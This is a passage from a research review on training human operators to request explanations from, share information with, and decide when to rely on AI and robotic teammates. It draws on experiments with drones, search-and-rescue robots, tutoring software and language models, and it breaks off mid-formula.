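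The reanalysis makes this less certain. Demir and colleagues reduced each conversation to a list of who sent each message and measured how often the same sender recurred, which they call the recurrence rate. They interpret it as a team's tendency to return to familiar patterns of communication. With only two senders, though, the rate depends entirely on how the messages are divided between them. An even split gives 50%, and a conversation in which the robot sends four messages out of five gives 68%. Higher recurrence, which here means a more one-sided conversation, was associated with better team performance (p = 0.018) but also with less accurate maps (p = 0.016). The two analyses don't agree well enough for a trainer to conclude how evenly an operator and a robot should share the talking.

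Some of the published statistics are also plainly misprints, including a correlation of 2.11 (correlations cannot exceed 1). Anyone reusing figures from the article by Chiou and colleagues should check the correction the journal published in September 2022.

### Why asking "why" had little to offer in this task

Operators whose robot refused to explain anything did not produce significantly less accurate maps than operators whose robot explained every change of plan. Asking a few more "why" questions was therefore unlikely to improve accuracy much.

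The video feed probably accounts for part of this. Operators could often see the debris blocking a door as the robot turned away, and they could see the hole when the robot went through a wall. Chiou and colleagues suggest that operators needed an explanation mainly when they missed the relevant moment. The researchers had assumed, without testing it beforehand, that a change of plan would call for an explanation. If the reason isn't visible, as when a software agent rejects an option because of a rule in its instructions, an operator who doesn't ask may never learn it.

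The robot also made no mistakes and always had good reasons for its actions. An operator who asked "why" could learn something about the building but could never discover that the robot had skipped a room in error. Operators therefore couldn't benefit from one of the main uses of an explanation request, which is checking the system's reasoning. The robot's and operator's goals never conflicted either. The researchers think explanations may matter more when a team has to settle such a conflict, for example when the robot's goal is to save its battery and the operator wants one more room searched.

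For these reasons, we can learn more from the experiment about how to encourage explanation requests than about their value. Speaking first during practice seems to have made operators readier to ask questions in general, but they mostly asked for the kind of information the task constantly required. The habit did not visibly spread to "why" questions. A trainer who wants operators to ask those should probably have them practise with a robot that does something unexpected during the session.

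No one in the experiment was explicitly trained to question the robot. An explicit course could tell operators that the robot can give reasons, show them examples of useful "why" questions, and have them ask one each time the robot departs from its plan. It could also teach them to use the answers, for instance by marking a blockage on the map as soon as the robot reports it. The pull-prime session did not increase "why" questions, but it included none of this instruction, so the result is not evidence that an explicit course would fail. The participants were also mostly university students, with an average age of 22, and were using an unfamiliar robot for the first time. Professional rescuers might need less encouragement to ask, or might already know which changes of plan are worth questioning.

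## What have other kinds of training done for people who work with AI teammates?

Researchers have taught people to share information with an AI teammate, to expect it to fail, to give it commands, to understand how it makes decisions and to judge when to rely on it. None of these courses focused on asking for explanations, but they show how much a short course can change the way people work with an AI, and whether the team's results improve as a result.

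### A drone crew with a quicker pilot

*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) compared three kinds of training for 30 teams operating a simulated drone. Each team had two participants, a navigator and a photographer, and a pilot they believed was a computer program. As in the search-and-rescue study, the pilot was actually a hidden researcher.

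The team's job was to photograph targets on the ground, and every photograph required the same sequence of messages. The navigator told the pilot where the target was and what speed and altitude limits applied. The pilot and the photographer then agreed on a speed and altitude that suited the camera settings. Finally, the photographer took the picture and told the others whether it was good enough. If anyone sent a message late, the whole team had to wait.

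All the teams spent 30 minutes on a slideshow and 40 minutes on a training mission, guided by a researcher. They then flew five 40-minute missions with 11 to 13 targets each, in a session that lasted about seven hours. Ten teams received each kind of training:

- **Control training** covered the controls, the roles and the basic sequence of messages.
- **Coordination training** also showed participants what information each teammate had, and encouraged them to pass on whatever was essential. During the training mission, the pilot waited only 20 seconds before sending or requesting key information, compared with 60 seconds in the other groups.
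- **Calibration training** warned participants that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes, so they would need to be persistent. During the training mission, the pilot was slow to respond, and the researcher told them to send their message again because it might be malfunctioning.

The pilot was quicker only in the training mission, so if coordination teams still communicated differently afterwards, it was because the participants had picked up a habit.

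Every mission after the first included two planned failures. Some were failures of the AI pilot. In one, it did not understand what it was told and kept asking for the same information. In another, it flew at the wrong speed and altitude. In the last mission, a simulated cyberattack sent the drone towards an enemy location while the pilot's messages said it was on course. Other failures affected the equipment: flight data disappeared from a screen, the photographer could no longer send messages to the pilot, or all the participants' screens shut down one after another. Teams had 5.5 to 10 minutes to overcome each failure.

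### The teams shared more but did not ask more

Johnson and colleagues expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and calibration training to help with pilot failures, but neither prediction held. The three groups overcame equipment failures at similar rates (p = 0.853), but the coordination teams overcame more pilot failures than the control teams (p = 0.024). That comparison is based on only thirty attempts per group, because each group had ten teams that each faced three pilot failures.

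The coordination teams also photographed targets more efficiently than the control teams (p = 0.007), though not significantly more efficiently than the calibration teams (p = 0.160). Teams started with 1,000 points for each target and lost one point for every second the drone spent near it, plus 200 if they missed the photograph. As in the search-and-rescue study, the p-values are probably too small, because the analysis appears to have treated hundreds of targets as independent observations. The effect was also modest, as the published F value implies that training accounted for less than 1% of the variation that other factors left unexplained.

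The clearest change was in communication. Johnson and colleagues calculated each team's anticipation ratio by dividing its pushes by its pulls. The ratio was higher in the coordination teams than in the control teams (p = 0.030) or the calibration teams (p = 0.006).

A team can raise this ratio by pushing more information or by pulling less. In a companion paper on the teams' messages, *Training and Verbal Communications in Human-Autonomy Teaming under Degraded Conditions*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2020) found that coordination teams pushed information more often than the other teams, while all three groups pulled equally often. So the training that improved performance led teammates to supply information sooner, but not to ask for more.

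This is a little surprising, because the quick pilot both sent and requested information early, but participants seem to have copied only the sending. One explanation is that the pilot's requests gave them a reason to send. A photographer who knows that the pilot will ask for the camera settings in 20 seconds can save time by sending them first. In the pull-prime training, the operators themselves practised asking, and they went on to ask more. People in both experiments may have kept doing what they had practised.

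It is hard to be sure that the pilot's behaviour caused the change, because the slideshow had also told coordination teams what their teammates could and couldn't see and encouraged them to share that information. Johnson and colleagues attribute the effect to entrainment, in which teammates come to match each other's timing and style of communication, but the slides alone might have been enough. An experiment could test the two explanations separately by giving some teams only the slides and others only the quick pilot.

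It is also unclear how long the habit lasts, and both papers cover only a single day. The 2020 paper reports that the extra pushing appeared to fade over time. The 2021 analysis of the anticipation ratio found no significant difference in how the groups changed from mission to mission (p = 0.131), but with ten teams in each group, it could easily have missed one.

### Why sharing helped with some failures

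When the pilot failed to understand a message, the remedy was to keep sending accurate information until it did. This was close to what coordination teams normally did, since they were already in the habit of sending information promptly. Equipment failures required more improvisation. If the photographer could no longer reach the pilot, for example, the team had to pass messages through the navigator. Coordination teams had practiced only the normal sequence, which probably explains why their training didn't help with these failures.

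These results are not strong evidence against teaching people to ask "why". The researchers counted two kinds of pull, inquiries about a teammate's status and repeated requests, but had no separate category for explanation requests, so participants may have asked the pilot for reasons without this showing up in the results. The pilot also had limited language, and none of the remedies for its failures required an explanation from it.

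In the cyberattack, asking the pilot where it was going could have made things worse, because its messages were false and the navigator would presumably have received a false answer. The team had to notice from other information that the drone was heading the wrong way and report this to an outside contact. Operators who learn to ask questions therefore also need to learn to check the answers against a source independent of the system.

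### Warning people that the AI will fail

Calibration training affected what people said about the pilot more than how they worked with it. Participants rated the statement "I trusted the pilot" on a five-point scale after the first and fifth missions. The calibration teams' ratings stayed about the same, and after the fifth mission they were higher than those of the control teams (p = 0.002) and the coordination teams (p = 0.049). Changes in trust did not differ significantly between the groups on a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence (p = 0.214).

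The warning did not help teams overcome pilot failures. Johnson and colleagues point out that only the pilot could fly the drone, so participants who doubted it could either keep working with it or give up. Knowing that an AI is unreliable is more useful to an operator who can take over the controls or get a second opinion.

It is also debatable whether the training calibrated anyone's trust, since a steady rating isn't necessarily accurate. By the end, the pilot had misunderstood messages, used the wrong settings and flown towards the enemy while reporting that all was well, so trusting it less than before would have been reasonable.

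The calibration teams had been told in advance that the pilot made mistakes, and had experienced a delay during practice, but they requested information no more often than teams that had received no warning. This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to encourage questions, though warning operators that a system is fallible may still be sensible for other reasons.

### Practising with the agent on a schedule

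The drone crews could not do their job without the pilot, but people may not use an assistant that is optional. *Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams* (Wu, Lange and colleagues, 2024) studied this in a virtual-reality game about running train lines. New stations and passengers kept appearing, and players had to add lines and trains before the stations became overcrowded. They could do this by hand or tell a software agent to do it.

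Eight volunteers completed the same tutorial and then two practice sessions. Four practised however they liked. The other four received scaffolded practice, in which an experimenter guided them. In their first session, they asked the agent to perform specific tasks on a fixed schedule. In the second, they chose what to do but had to use the agent for one action every 30 seconds. Everyone then played four test sessions.

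All four guided players used the agent in the test sessions, on average about once for every twelve actions they performed themselves. Only one of the self-paced players used it. With groups this small, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in seven. In a second pilot study, five more volunteers received guided practice and all used the agent, but the study had no self-paced group for comparison. The paper's discussion mentions eleven guided participants, although its methods describe only nine.

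Using the agent did not help the guided players deliver more passengers, the study's measure of performance. Wu and colleagues suggest that players who practised freely may have learned more about designing a good train network, while the guided players learned more about using the agent.

*Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, had more encouraging results. It compared guided and self-paced practice on an unfamiliar logistics task. Guided participants again worked with the agent more robustly, and this time their teams tended to score higher. The agent made the most difference when the stakes in the game were highest. The researchers found this in an analysis done after the experiment, so it needs a separate test. If it holds up, training people to use an agent at the right moments may matter more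 than training them to use it more often.

Wu and colleagues had players call on the agent repeatedly, whereas the pull-prime operators opened one practice conversation with a question. Wu and colleagues suggest that repetition made using the agent routine, so it required little effort later. A trainer could easily adapt this method by having operators ask a "why" question at regular intervals. But on a fixed schedule, they would also ask when nothing needs explaining, and they might learn to ask out of habit instead of in response to something unexpected.

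### Reading about the agent or flying with it

Operators who already know how a system makes decisions may have less need to ask for explanations. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, tested two ways of giving them that knowledge. Sixty participants each flew a simulated aircraft alongside a second one controlled by an AI agent. In four rounds of four minutes each, the team had to find out which targets were hostile and what weapons they had. Identifying a weapon meant flying within its range, so it made sense to give that task to the agent, whose aircraft could withstand more damage than the participant's.

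The researchers divided participants into three groups of twenty. One group read a six-page document about how the agent chose its targets and what it was good and bad at. Another flew a practice round with the agent. The control group learned how to command the agent but received no details about its behaviour. The readers and the control group also had a practice round, but without the agent.

Average scores were almost the same, at 1,287 for the readers, 1,295 for those who had practised with the agent and 1,275 for the control group. Individual scores varied much more, with standard deviations of 140 to 253.

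The training did affect strategy. Both trained groups sent the agent to identify weapons more often than the control group did (p = 0.021). The difference was greatest in the first two rounds, after which the control group began to adopt the same strategy, so the training gave people a head start of perhaps eight minutes. That made little difference in a game where players only lost points for an early mistake, but it could matter a great deal in a real mission.

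Each method also had a drawback. Many readers gave all the dangerous work to the agent, which was safe but limited their scores to about 1,300. Higher scores required finishing early, and the agent alone could not identify every weapon in time. Eight readers said they needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read. Participants who had practised with the agent were more willing to let it choose its own priorities, but reported more effort (p = 0.016) and more frustration (p = 0.027).

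Neither method clearly improved people's mental models. At the end, participants predicted what the agent would do in three situations. The readers averaged 1.85 correct answers, those who had practised with the agent 1.84 and the control group 1.50, differences that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). One question was whether the agent would prioritise a quarter of the map that had six more targets than the others. It would not, because its rule required a lead of at least seven. Only 45% of the readers answered correctly, although their document described how the agent made decisions. Most participants considered the formulas behind such rules too complicated to use during the game.

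In interviews, 23 participants said it was useful to know how the agent chose its route and targets, because they could then predict what it would do. Thirteen mentioned knowing its strengths and weaknesses. Operators could also learn these things by asking questions such as "Why did you fly past that target?", but participants in this game could only send the agent commands. A briefing can answer general questions like this before the mission, which saves the operator some interruptions. The operator may still need to ask questions when the agent does something the briefing did not cover.

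### Learning when to rely on the AI

An operator may not need to know how an AI works if they know which of its answers to accept. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried to teach this to online workers answering questions about short passages. For each question, workers could write their own answer or let a simulated AI answer for them. The questions covered eleven topics, including soccer, politics and music, and the AI was always right on some and always wrong on others.

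Fifty workers completed nine training questions. After each one, they saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. The program then showed them two similar questions that called for opposite decisions about using the AI, along with words typical of the topic, to help them see where the lesson applied. Finally, they wrote the lesson in their own words and could reread it during a fifteen-question test.

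Another fifty workers took the test without training but, unlike the trained workers, could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The researchers scored each answer by how closely its words matched those of the correct answer, with 100 as a perfect score.

| | Trained, AI's answer hidden | Untrained, AI's answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| Questions the worker answered | 67.6 | 57.6 |
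| Questions the worker left to the AI | 50.7 | 57.8 |

The trained workers were better at recognising when they could manage without the AI, but worse at choosing when to use it. Part of the reason may be that untrained workers could press the AI button whenever its answer matched their own, which was quicker than entering the answer themselves. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how training affects recognising when to ignore the AI than of the training's overall value.

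Only 25 of the 50 trained workers worked out the right lessons. Some drew conclusions that were too broad, such as "AI is good at people" when it was good at musicians. Those who learned the right lessons scored 62.8 on the test, and the rest scored 53.5. Careful readers may have been better at both the lessons and the test, so the gap doesn't prove that the lessons caused the higher scores. Even workers who understood the lessons often failed to follow them. Another 50 workers took a simpler course that highlighted influential words but left out the contrasting questions, and only 14 of them found the right lessons.

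Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, no longer left people to work out the lessons for themselves. Their program looked for groups of similar cases in which people without training relied on the AI too much or too little. For each group, it calculated how much a simple rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would help:

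gain = mistakes made by habit − mistakes made by following the rule

Suppose people usually make 30 mistakes on 100 images of empty highways at night, and would make 18 if they always used the AI's answer. The rule "use the AI for empty highways at night" then has a gain of 12. The program kept rules with a large enough gain. A language model described each group of cases in plain words, and improved the description by looking at cases that the first version had wrongly included or left out.

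Training began with a fact sheet about the AI's accuracy on different kinds of cases. For each rule, participants then tried an example, found out whether they and the AI had been right, and read the rule with other examples. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

In one experiment, participants decided whether blurred road images contained a traffic light. On average, people working alone were right 72% of the time, and the AI was right 78% of the time. The training improved the accuracy of people working with the AI by 5.2% compared with no training. In a second experiment, participants answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, which also gave a one-sentence explanation of each answer. The training had no effect on their performance. Showing people the recommendations during the task without training them first made them do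 worse.

It isn't clear why the training worked for traffic lights and not for the questions. Perhaps people could recognise a kind of road scene more easily than the kind of question GPT-3.5 tended to get wrong. Lessons about one model's weaknesses may not apply to its successor, so a trainer would have to check them whenever the model changed.

Mozannar and colleagues also describe a third option, in which the person works with the AI to reach an answer, but they leave it for future research. Asking for an explanation would fall under this option. An operator who is unsure whether a rule applies could question the AI before deciding whether to accept its answer.

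### What the National Academies found missing

In 2022, a National Academies committee listed ten gaps in research on training human-AI teams, and none is specifically about teaching people to ask an AI for its reasons. The committee also said that people need training in how to interact with an AI teammate, and recommended that training intended to build trust focus on explanations and transparency. *Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (2026) examined the broader question of whether people can efficiently learn the teamwork skills they need to work with AI agents.

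The committee recommends testing methods that already work for all-human teams. In procedural training, people repeat the standard steps of a task. In cross-training, they learn their teammates' jobs. In perturbation training, the trainer disrupts the task so the team has to adapt. Perturbation training looks particularly suitable for teaching people to ask questions, because it would include the unexpected events that the search robot's practice session lacked. The committee also wants teams to train with AI that is sometimes wrong, which would let operators practice deciding when to check an answer.

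Johnson and colleagues addressed another gap on the list, the use of an AI teammate as a coach. They developed their coordination training as an alternative to perturbation training, and suggest that future courses combine the two. Their results support combining them, because a well-behaved pilot taught teams a useful routine but left them no better prepared when an equipment failure made that routine impossible.

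Another gap is how to keep training up to date as AI systems change. This has become more pressing with language models, which companies replace often. A habit such as checking an answer against an independent source is more likely to remain useful after an update than a list of the current model's weak topics.

### How the courses compare

| Study | What people learned | Method and length | Effect on how they worked | Effect on results |
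|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues, coordination | To share key information early | 30 minutes of slides and a 40-minute mission with a quick pilot | More pushing, no more pulling | More pilot failures overcome and better efficiency than controls |
| Johnson and colleagues, calibration | To expect mistakes and persist | 30 minutes of slides and a 40-minute mission with a slow reply | Steadier trust on one of two measures | No significant improvement |
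| Wu and colleagues | To give tasks to an agent | Two guided practice sessions | More use of the agent | No improvement |
| Lange and colleagues | To use an agent's help | Guided early practice | More robust teamwork | Tendency to higher scores |
| Bowers and colleagues | How the agent behaves | A six-page document or one practice round | Earlier use of a better division of work | Similar scores |
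| Mozannar and colleagues, passages | When to let the AI answer | Nine examples with lessons written by the trainee | Better judgment of when to answer alone | Similar overall scores |
| Mozannar and colleagues, images and questions | When to use or ignore the AI | A fact sheet and one lesson per rule | Main findings concern accuracy | 5.2% gain on images, none on questions |

Training often changed how people worked without improving their results. The two clearest improvements came when the training addressed a cause of mistakes or delays. Drone crews had been waiting for information, and people looking at blurred images had not known when the AI was more reliable than they were. Wu and colleagues' players used the agent more, but a lack of help from it may not have been what limited their results.

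A course in asking for explanations would probably have the same limitation. It can improve results only if operators make mistakes because they don't know the AI's reasons, and if the answers help them avoid those mistakes. A trainer could check this before designing the course by reviewing past errors and counting how many a good answer to a "why" question would have prevented.

Coordination training took no longer than control training. Both groups had a slideshow and a practice mission, and the researchers changed only some of the slides and how the pilot behaved. An organisation that already runs practice missions could add explanation requests in the same way.

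## Can people be taught to ask better questions?

Adding explanation requests to practice missions makes sense only if people can learn to ask better questions. Education researchers have tested this far more often than researchers who study operators have. They mostly tested lessons meant to help students understand a text or a lecture, and those lessons usually work. Lessons in asking a computer for help have changed how students ask but have done less for their learning.

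### What teachers taught and how much it helped

Rosenshine, Meister and Chapman (1996), in *Teaching Students to Generate Questions*, reviewed experiments in which students learned to make up questions about what they had read. Overall, the students' comprehension improved, and the tests always used new material. The review reports the gains as effect sizes, which compare two groups' averages with the spread of individual scores:

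effect size = (trained average − untrained average) / standard deviation

On standardised tests, the median effect size was 0.36, enough to move an average student to the 64th percentile. On tests the experimenters wrote, it was 0.86, enough to move the same student to the 81st. Experimenters probably tend to write tests that suit what they taught, so the smaller figure is a safer guide to what students would gain elsewhere. A trainer who tests operators only on missions that closely resemble the practice ones could overestimate a course's benefit in the same way.

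Most beginners need something concrete to start a question with. The review grouped the experiments by the kind of prompt teachers supplied, according to *Pedagogical Agents for Fostering Question-Asking Skills in Children* (Alaimi, Law and colleagues, 2020). Some teachers gave students signal words such as "who", "where", "why" and "how", while others asked for a particular type of question or provided examples. Signal words worked best overall. In a later chapter, *Converging Findings on Classroom Instruction*, Rosenshine recommends that teachers also demonstrate how to use such prompts, support students in their first attempts and give them a lot of practice.

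Alaimi and colleagues tried using software to teach children to ask better questions. Over three days in one week, 95 French fifth-graders read short articles on a tablet. The program gave them an answer, such as "6 different Nobel prizes", and they had to work out a question that would lead to it. The practice session steered some children towards questions that the article answered and others towards questions that went beyond it. Both groups then asked more questions that went beyond the article.

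So practising one type of question can also help with another, though there was no visible sign of this when the search-and-rescue operators opened a conversation with their robot. However, every child in the experiment practised, so they may have improved partly because they were getting used to the exercise.

### King's question stems

A question stem supplies most of a sentence and leaves blanks for the subject matter. In *Comparison of Self-Questioning, Summarizing, and Notetaking-Review as Strategies for Learning From Lectures*, King (1992) tested a set of thirteen stems with 56 college students on a remedial study skills course. The stems included "How does … affect …?", "What is the difference between … and …?" and "What do you think would happen if …?" After a lecture on the media in political campaigns, a student might complete the first as "How does television advertising affect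 turnout?"

The students belonged to three classes, and King randomly assigned each class to a study method. All the students watched videotaped lectures and took notes. One class then wrote and answered questions about the lecture, another summarised it in their own words, and the third went over their notes as usual.

The questioning class had one 50-minute training session. The instructor explained how the method helps, then thought aloud as she turned stems into questions and answered them. Students wrote their own questions and read them to the class. If a question did not link ideas from the lecture, the instructor suggested a better one and explained why it was better. Four practice sessions followed, two in small groups and two alone, with the stems on a screen throughout.

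The screen was blank for the final lecture. Students had 15 minutes to study before a multiple-choice test and took another test on the same lecture a week later. King adjusted the results for differences in an earlier test or set of notes.

| | Questioning | Summarising | Reviewing notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score after the lecture (out of 100) | 67.2 | 75.6 | 59.5 |
| Score a week later (out of 100) | 50.9 | 45.0 | 33.7 |
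| Share of the lecture's ideas in students' notes | 17.0% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

Both trained classes did better than the note reviewers on the first test. A week later, only the questioning class did significantly better than the note reviewers, with an effect size of 0.87. Its lead over the summarising class could easily have been due to chance, so the experiment does not show that questioning is a better method than summarising.

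The trained students also recorded more of the lecture's ideas in their notes, although nobody had taught them note-taking and their notes were no longer than the other students'. Perhaps they listened differently because they knew they would have to use the material. If operators react the same way, learning to ask questions could also help them notice what they don't know, a step that the search-and-rescue operators hardly practised.

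King had only one class per method, so the study could not separate the effect of the training from other differences between the classes. A bigger problem for operator training is that the students answered their own questions. Working out the answers may have taught them more than thinking of the questions did, and the success of the summarising class suggests that any active work on the lecture would have helped. An operator who types a question and reads the reply does much less of that work.

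### A program that taught students when to ask for help

High-school students using tutoring software are in a position closer to the operator's, because they have to decide whether to carry on alone or ask the machine. The Geometry Cognitive Tutor takes students through problems and marks each step as right or wrong. Students can ask for increasingly specific hints or look up theorems in a glossary.

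Many students use hints badly. In an earlier study, 30% of students' actions were requests for one hint after another, made too quickly for them to read the hints. Others avoided hints, and some believed that only weak people ask for them.

Roll, Aleven and colleagues (2011), in *Improving students' help-seeking skills using metacognitive feedback in an intelligent tutoring system*, added a second program, the Help Tutor, which commented on how students used the help. It compared each action with a model of good help-seeking. Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues, in *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems yields robust learning*, describe when students should ask for help under this model:

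- when a step is unfamiliar
- when they have no clear idea what to do
- when they have made a mistake and don't know how to fix it

Students should seek more specific help when a step is less familiar. A student who half remembers a theorem should look in the glossary, and one who is lost should ask for a hint. Students should also take time to read each hint before requesting another. The model accepted any reasonable action and flagged only behaviour that earlier data had shown to be ineffective.

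A student who kept trying a step that was probably too hard might see a message beginning "Perhaps you should ask for a hint". One who rushed might see "Try to slow down". The Help Tutor never praised students for using help well, which Koedinger and colleagues later thought was unfortunate.

Roll and colleagues tested the program in two classroom studies, each with a comparison group that used the ordinary geometry software. The first study had 58 students. The second had 67 and added a short lesson on seeking help, with video examples. It also added exercises in which students predicted whether they could apply a theorem and then found out whether they were right.

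*Towards Tutoring Metacognition*, the researchers' project page, reports that the Help Tutor classified 17% of students' actions in the first study as help-seeking errors, and that students who made more of these errors learned less geometry (a correlation of −0.42). In both studies, students used hints better while the Help Tutor was running, but the improvement became reliable only after extended use.

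Some of the improvement lasted. In the month after the second study, when everyone was using the ordinary software, the trained students spent an average of 12 seconds reading a hint before asking for the next, compared with 8 seconds in the comparison group. They also tended to stop at an earlier hint, though this difference was less certain (p = 0.06). These measures show that the trained students kept reading hints more carefully, but not that they had become better at recognising when they needed one.

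Before these follow-up results, Koedinger and colleagues had found reasons to doubt that students had absorbed the lessons. The Help Tutor did not change what students did first on a new step, before any message appeared. On a paper test, trained students gave better answers to questions about imaginary help-seeking dilemmas but made no better use of the hints printed beside some problems, so knowing when to ask was apparently not enough to make them do it. Interviews suggested that students disliked the program's comments even when they agreed with them.

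### Why students learned no more geometry

Better help-seeking did not improve students' geometry scores in either study. Roll and colleagues describe the results as a "virtual tie" across three units, so it seems unlikely that a small gain went undetected because there were too few students.

One possible reason is that students who don't care about geometry both misuse hints and learn little. Misusing hints would then be correlated with learning little without causing it, and correcting the misuse wouldn't make the students more interested. A trainer who found that good operators ask more questions would face the same difficulty, since careful people might simply ask more.

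Roll and colleagues also point out that the Help Tutor checked how long students spent on a hint but not what they did with it. Koedinger and colleagues describe another experiment with the geometry software that supports this explanation. One version made students name the theorem behind each step and told them whether they were right. These students solved fewer problems in the same time, yet they did as well on ordinary problems as students who had not given reasons. They were also better at spotting problems that could not be solved with the information given, which is hard for someone who only judges by how a diagram looks.

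The feedback seems to have mattered. When the researchers asked students to type explanations but gave no feedback, most ignored the request or wrote poor explanations. An operator course may therefore need to check how operators use an answer as well as whether they ask for one. For example, after the robot explains a change of route, the trainer could ask the operator what the robot will do at the next blocked door.

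### Practice in questioning language models

A few recent studies have trained people to work with language models. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school a two-hour workshop on how language models work and why their answers can be wrong or incomplete. In small groups, the pupils predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result, and revised the prompt or asked another question.

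Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the researchers had left important information out of half of the prompts without telling the pupils. The analysis covers 76 pupils who attended the workshop and 40 who did not.

Workshop pupils accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, and the others accepted 66.7%. After accepting one, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. Together, these figures suggest that workshop pupils used an incomplete prompt and asked nothing more roughly 21% of the time, compared with 48% for the others. Such a large change after two hours is encouraging.

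The effect on their work was smaller. Workshop pupils scored 11.4 out of 20 on average, and the others scored 10.3 (p = 0.040). Within the workshop group, answers scored about 5 points higher when pupils asked follow-up questions, but this was not the case in the other group. Trained pupils may have asked more useful questions, or the ones who asked may have been more diligent. Clerc and colleagues recorded whether pupils asked a follow-up question but not what they asked, so we can't tell how many asked for a reason.

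The researchers had to assign whole classes according to the school timetable, so the groups may also have differed in ability from the start. They did not test the pupils' knowledge of science beforehand or report whether the new habits lasted beyond two days.

Reading about a chatbot's weaknesses seems to do much less. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned high-school seniors either to a control group or to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. They adopted wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time, and the text did not reduce this. According to a summary published by the University of Warwick, the text made students more likely to ignore correct suggestions.

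The practical exercises in Clerc and colleagues' workshop may explain why it worked better than a text, but the tasks also differed. An incomplete answer to a science problem may be easier to recognise than a wrong answer to a puzzle.

General warnings may do harm. Peters and Scharlau ran two image-classification experiments in which an AI gave increasingly poor advice. Telling people to be sceptical of the AI did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse, according to TRR 318, a German research centre. The drone crews who had heard that their pilot made mistakes didn't ask it for more information. A course in questioning probably needs to give people something specific to look for.

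### Learning to state what you want

Other courses teach people to give a language model clearer instructions. This is a different skill from asking it for reasons, but both require people to work out what they want from it and put that into words.

Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, randomly assigned 30 beginners to two kinds of training. One group practised writing complete requirements for small applications, such as a game or a travel adviser, and received automatic feedback on what was missing or wrong. If learners had swapped the rows and columns of a game board, the program prompted them to check the dimensions. The other group received conventional training in writing prompts. The first group's scores rose by 20% and the second's by 1%. Conventional lessons often focus on tricks such as giving the model a role to play, and beginners who learn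 these still have to decide what to ask for.

A shorter course had less certain results. In *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, Tran, Marwan and Price (2026) taught engineering students to describe a programming task by stating the input, the output, how the input becomes the output, and an example. The 45-minute lesson included three practice problems. A control group spent the same time learning to read computer code. The researchers randomly assigned sessions, rather than individuals, to the two lessons and analysed the results of 55 students.

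On a test of eight problems, the prompting group improved by 10.8 percentage points and the control group by 1.1 (p = 0.056). That is less than one extra problem solved, and some of it may have come from practising on the same kind of problem as the test.

Students' confidence in their prompting grew much faster than their skill. Confidence rose by 35.4 points out of 100 in the prompting group and by 21.9 in the control group, whose lesson had not covered prompting. Clerc and colleagues also found that pupils' ratings of their own knowledge and habits did not predict how they used the chatbot. Feedback forms could easily make an ineffective course look successful, so it is better to record what operators ask.

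### From the classroom to the control room

The education studies make it likely that operators can learn to ask better questions, but they are weaker evidence that this will improve operators' work. King's students had 15 minutes to think about a lecture after it ended, while the triage experts had patients getting worse as they read. Operators could still use King's method after a mission, when they have time to review a recording and work out answers for themselves. That might improve their mental model of the system, but it wouldn't give them practice in deciding quickly whether a question is worth the interruption.

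Students and operators also have different aims. Skipping to the last hint defeats the purpose of a student's exercise, but an operator who has to send a rescue team through the right door may be sensible to go straight to the answer. A trainer who copied the Help Tutor's rules unchanged could slow operators down needlessly.

The Help Tutor's design also relied on the hints being correct and on students needing help mainly when they were unsure. The geometry software marked a wrong step immediately, but an operator who makes the same mistake as the AI system may get no warning, so learning to ask only when in doubt would not help. Students could learn when to ask for hints without any practice in deciding whether to believe them.

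Feedback on questions is also harder to arrange at work. King's instructor could explain why a question was weak, and the Help Tutor could evaluate a request because it had the solution and an estimate of what each student knew. During a real mission, often nobody knows which question would have revealed a problem. Simulation is probably the best place to teach the skill, because the trainer planted the problems and knows which questions would reveal them.

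Whether operators use what they were taught may depend heavily on the job. Koedinger and colleagues studied "gaming", when students get through the software by guessing or misusing hints. In a year of data, differences between lessons explained 55% of the variation in gaming, while stable differences between students could explain at most 16%. The software's scoring also gave students little reason to ask before guessing, because it penalised a wrong first attempt no more than a request for a hint. An organisation that judges its operators only on speed would create a similar incentive and could undo much of their training.

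Operators have some advantages over these students. A rescuer has more reason to care about the answer than a teenager learning about angles does, and an employer can repeat the training. King's students spent five class sessions learning and practising their method, and the Help Tutor's effects became reliable only with extended use. The search-and-rescue operators practised asking in only one short conversation.

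## What should the training teach about when to ask and what to ask?

Practice won't help operators much if they learn to ask at the wrong moments or about the wrong things. Each request takes time and attention away from the task, so a course has to cover when a question is worth asking as well as how to word it.

Chiou and colleagues divide a request for information into five steps. An operator who receives the information without asking skips three of them: noticing that information is missing, forming the question and sending it. These three steps use the operator's eyes and hands, which the rest of the job also requires.

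Training could make some of these steps easier. Operators who have rehearsed a few short questions don't have to compose them under pressure, and they can save less urgent questions for quiet periods. Chiou and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that teams avoid extra workload when they communicate during downtime instead of at the last minute. Noticing a gap in their own knowledge is probably the hardest step to teach operators.

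### Is the answer worth the interruption?

The following rule is this reference's own illustration, and nobody has tested it as a training aid. It applies to an operator who would otherwise accept the system's output. The operator should ask for an explanation if:

p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·M > c

- **p** is the chance that the output is wrong.
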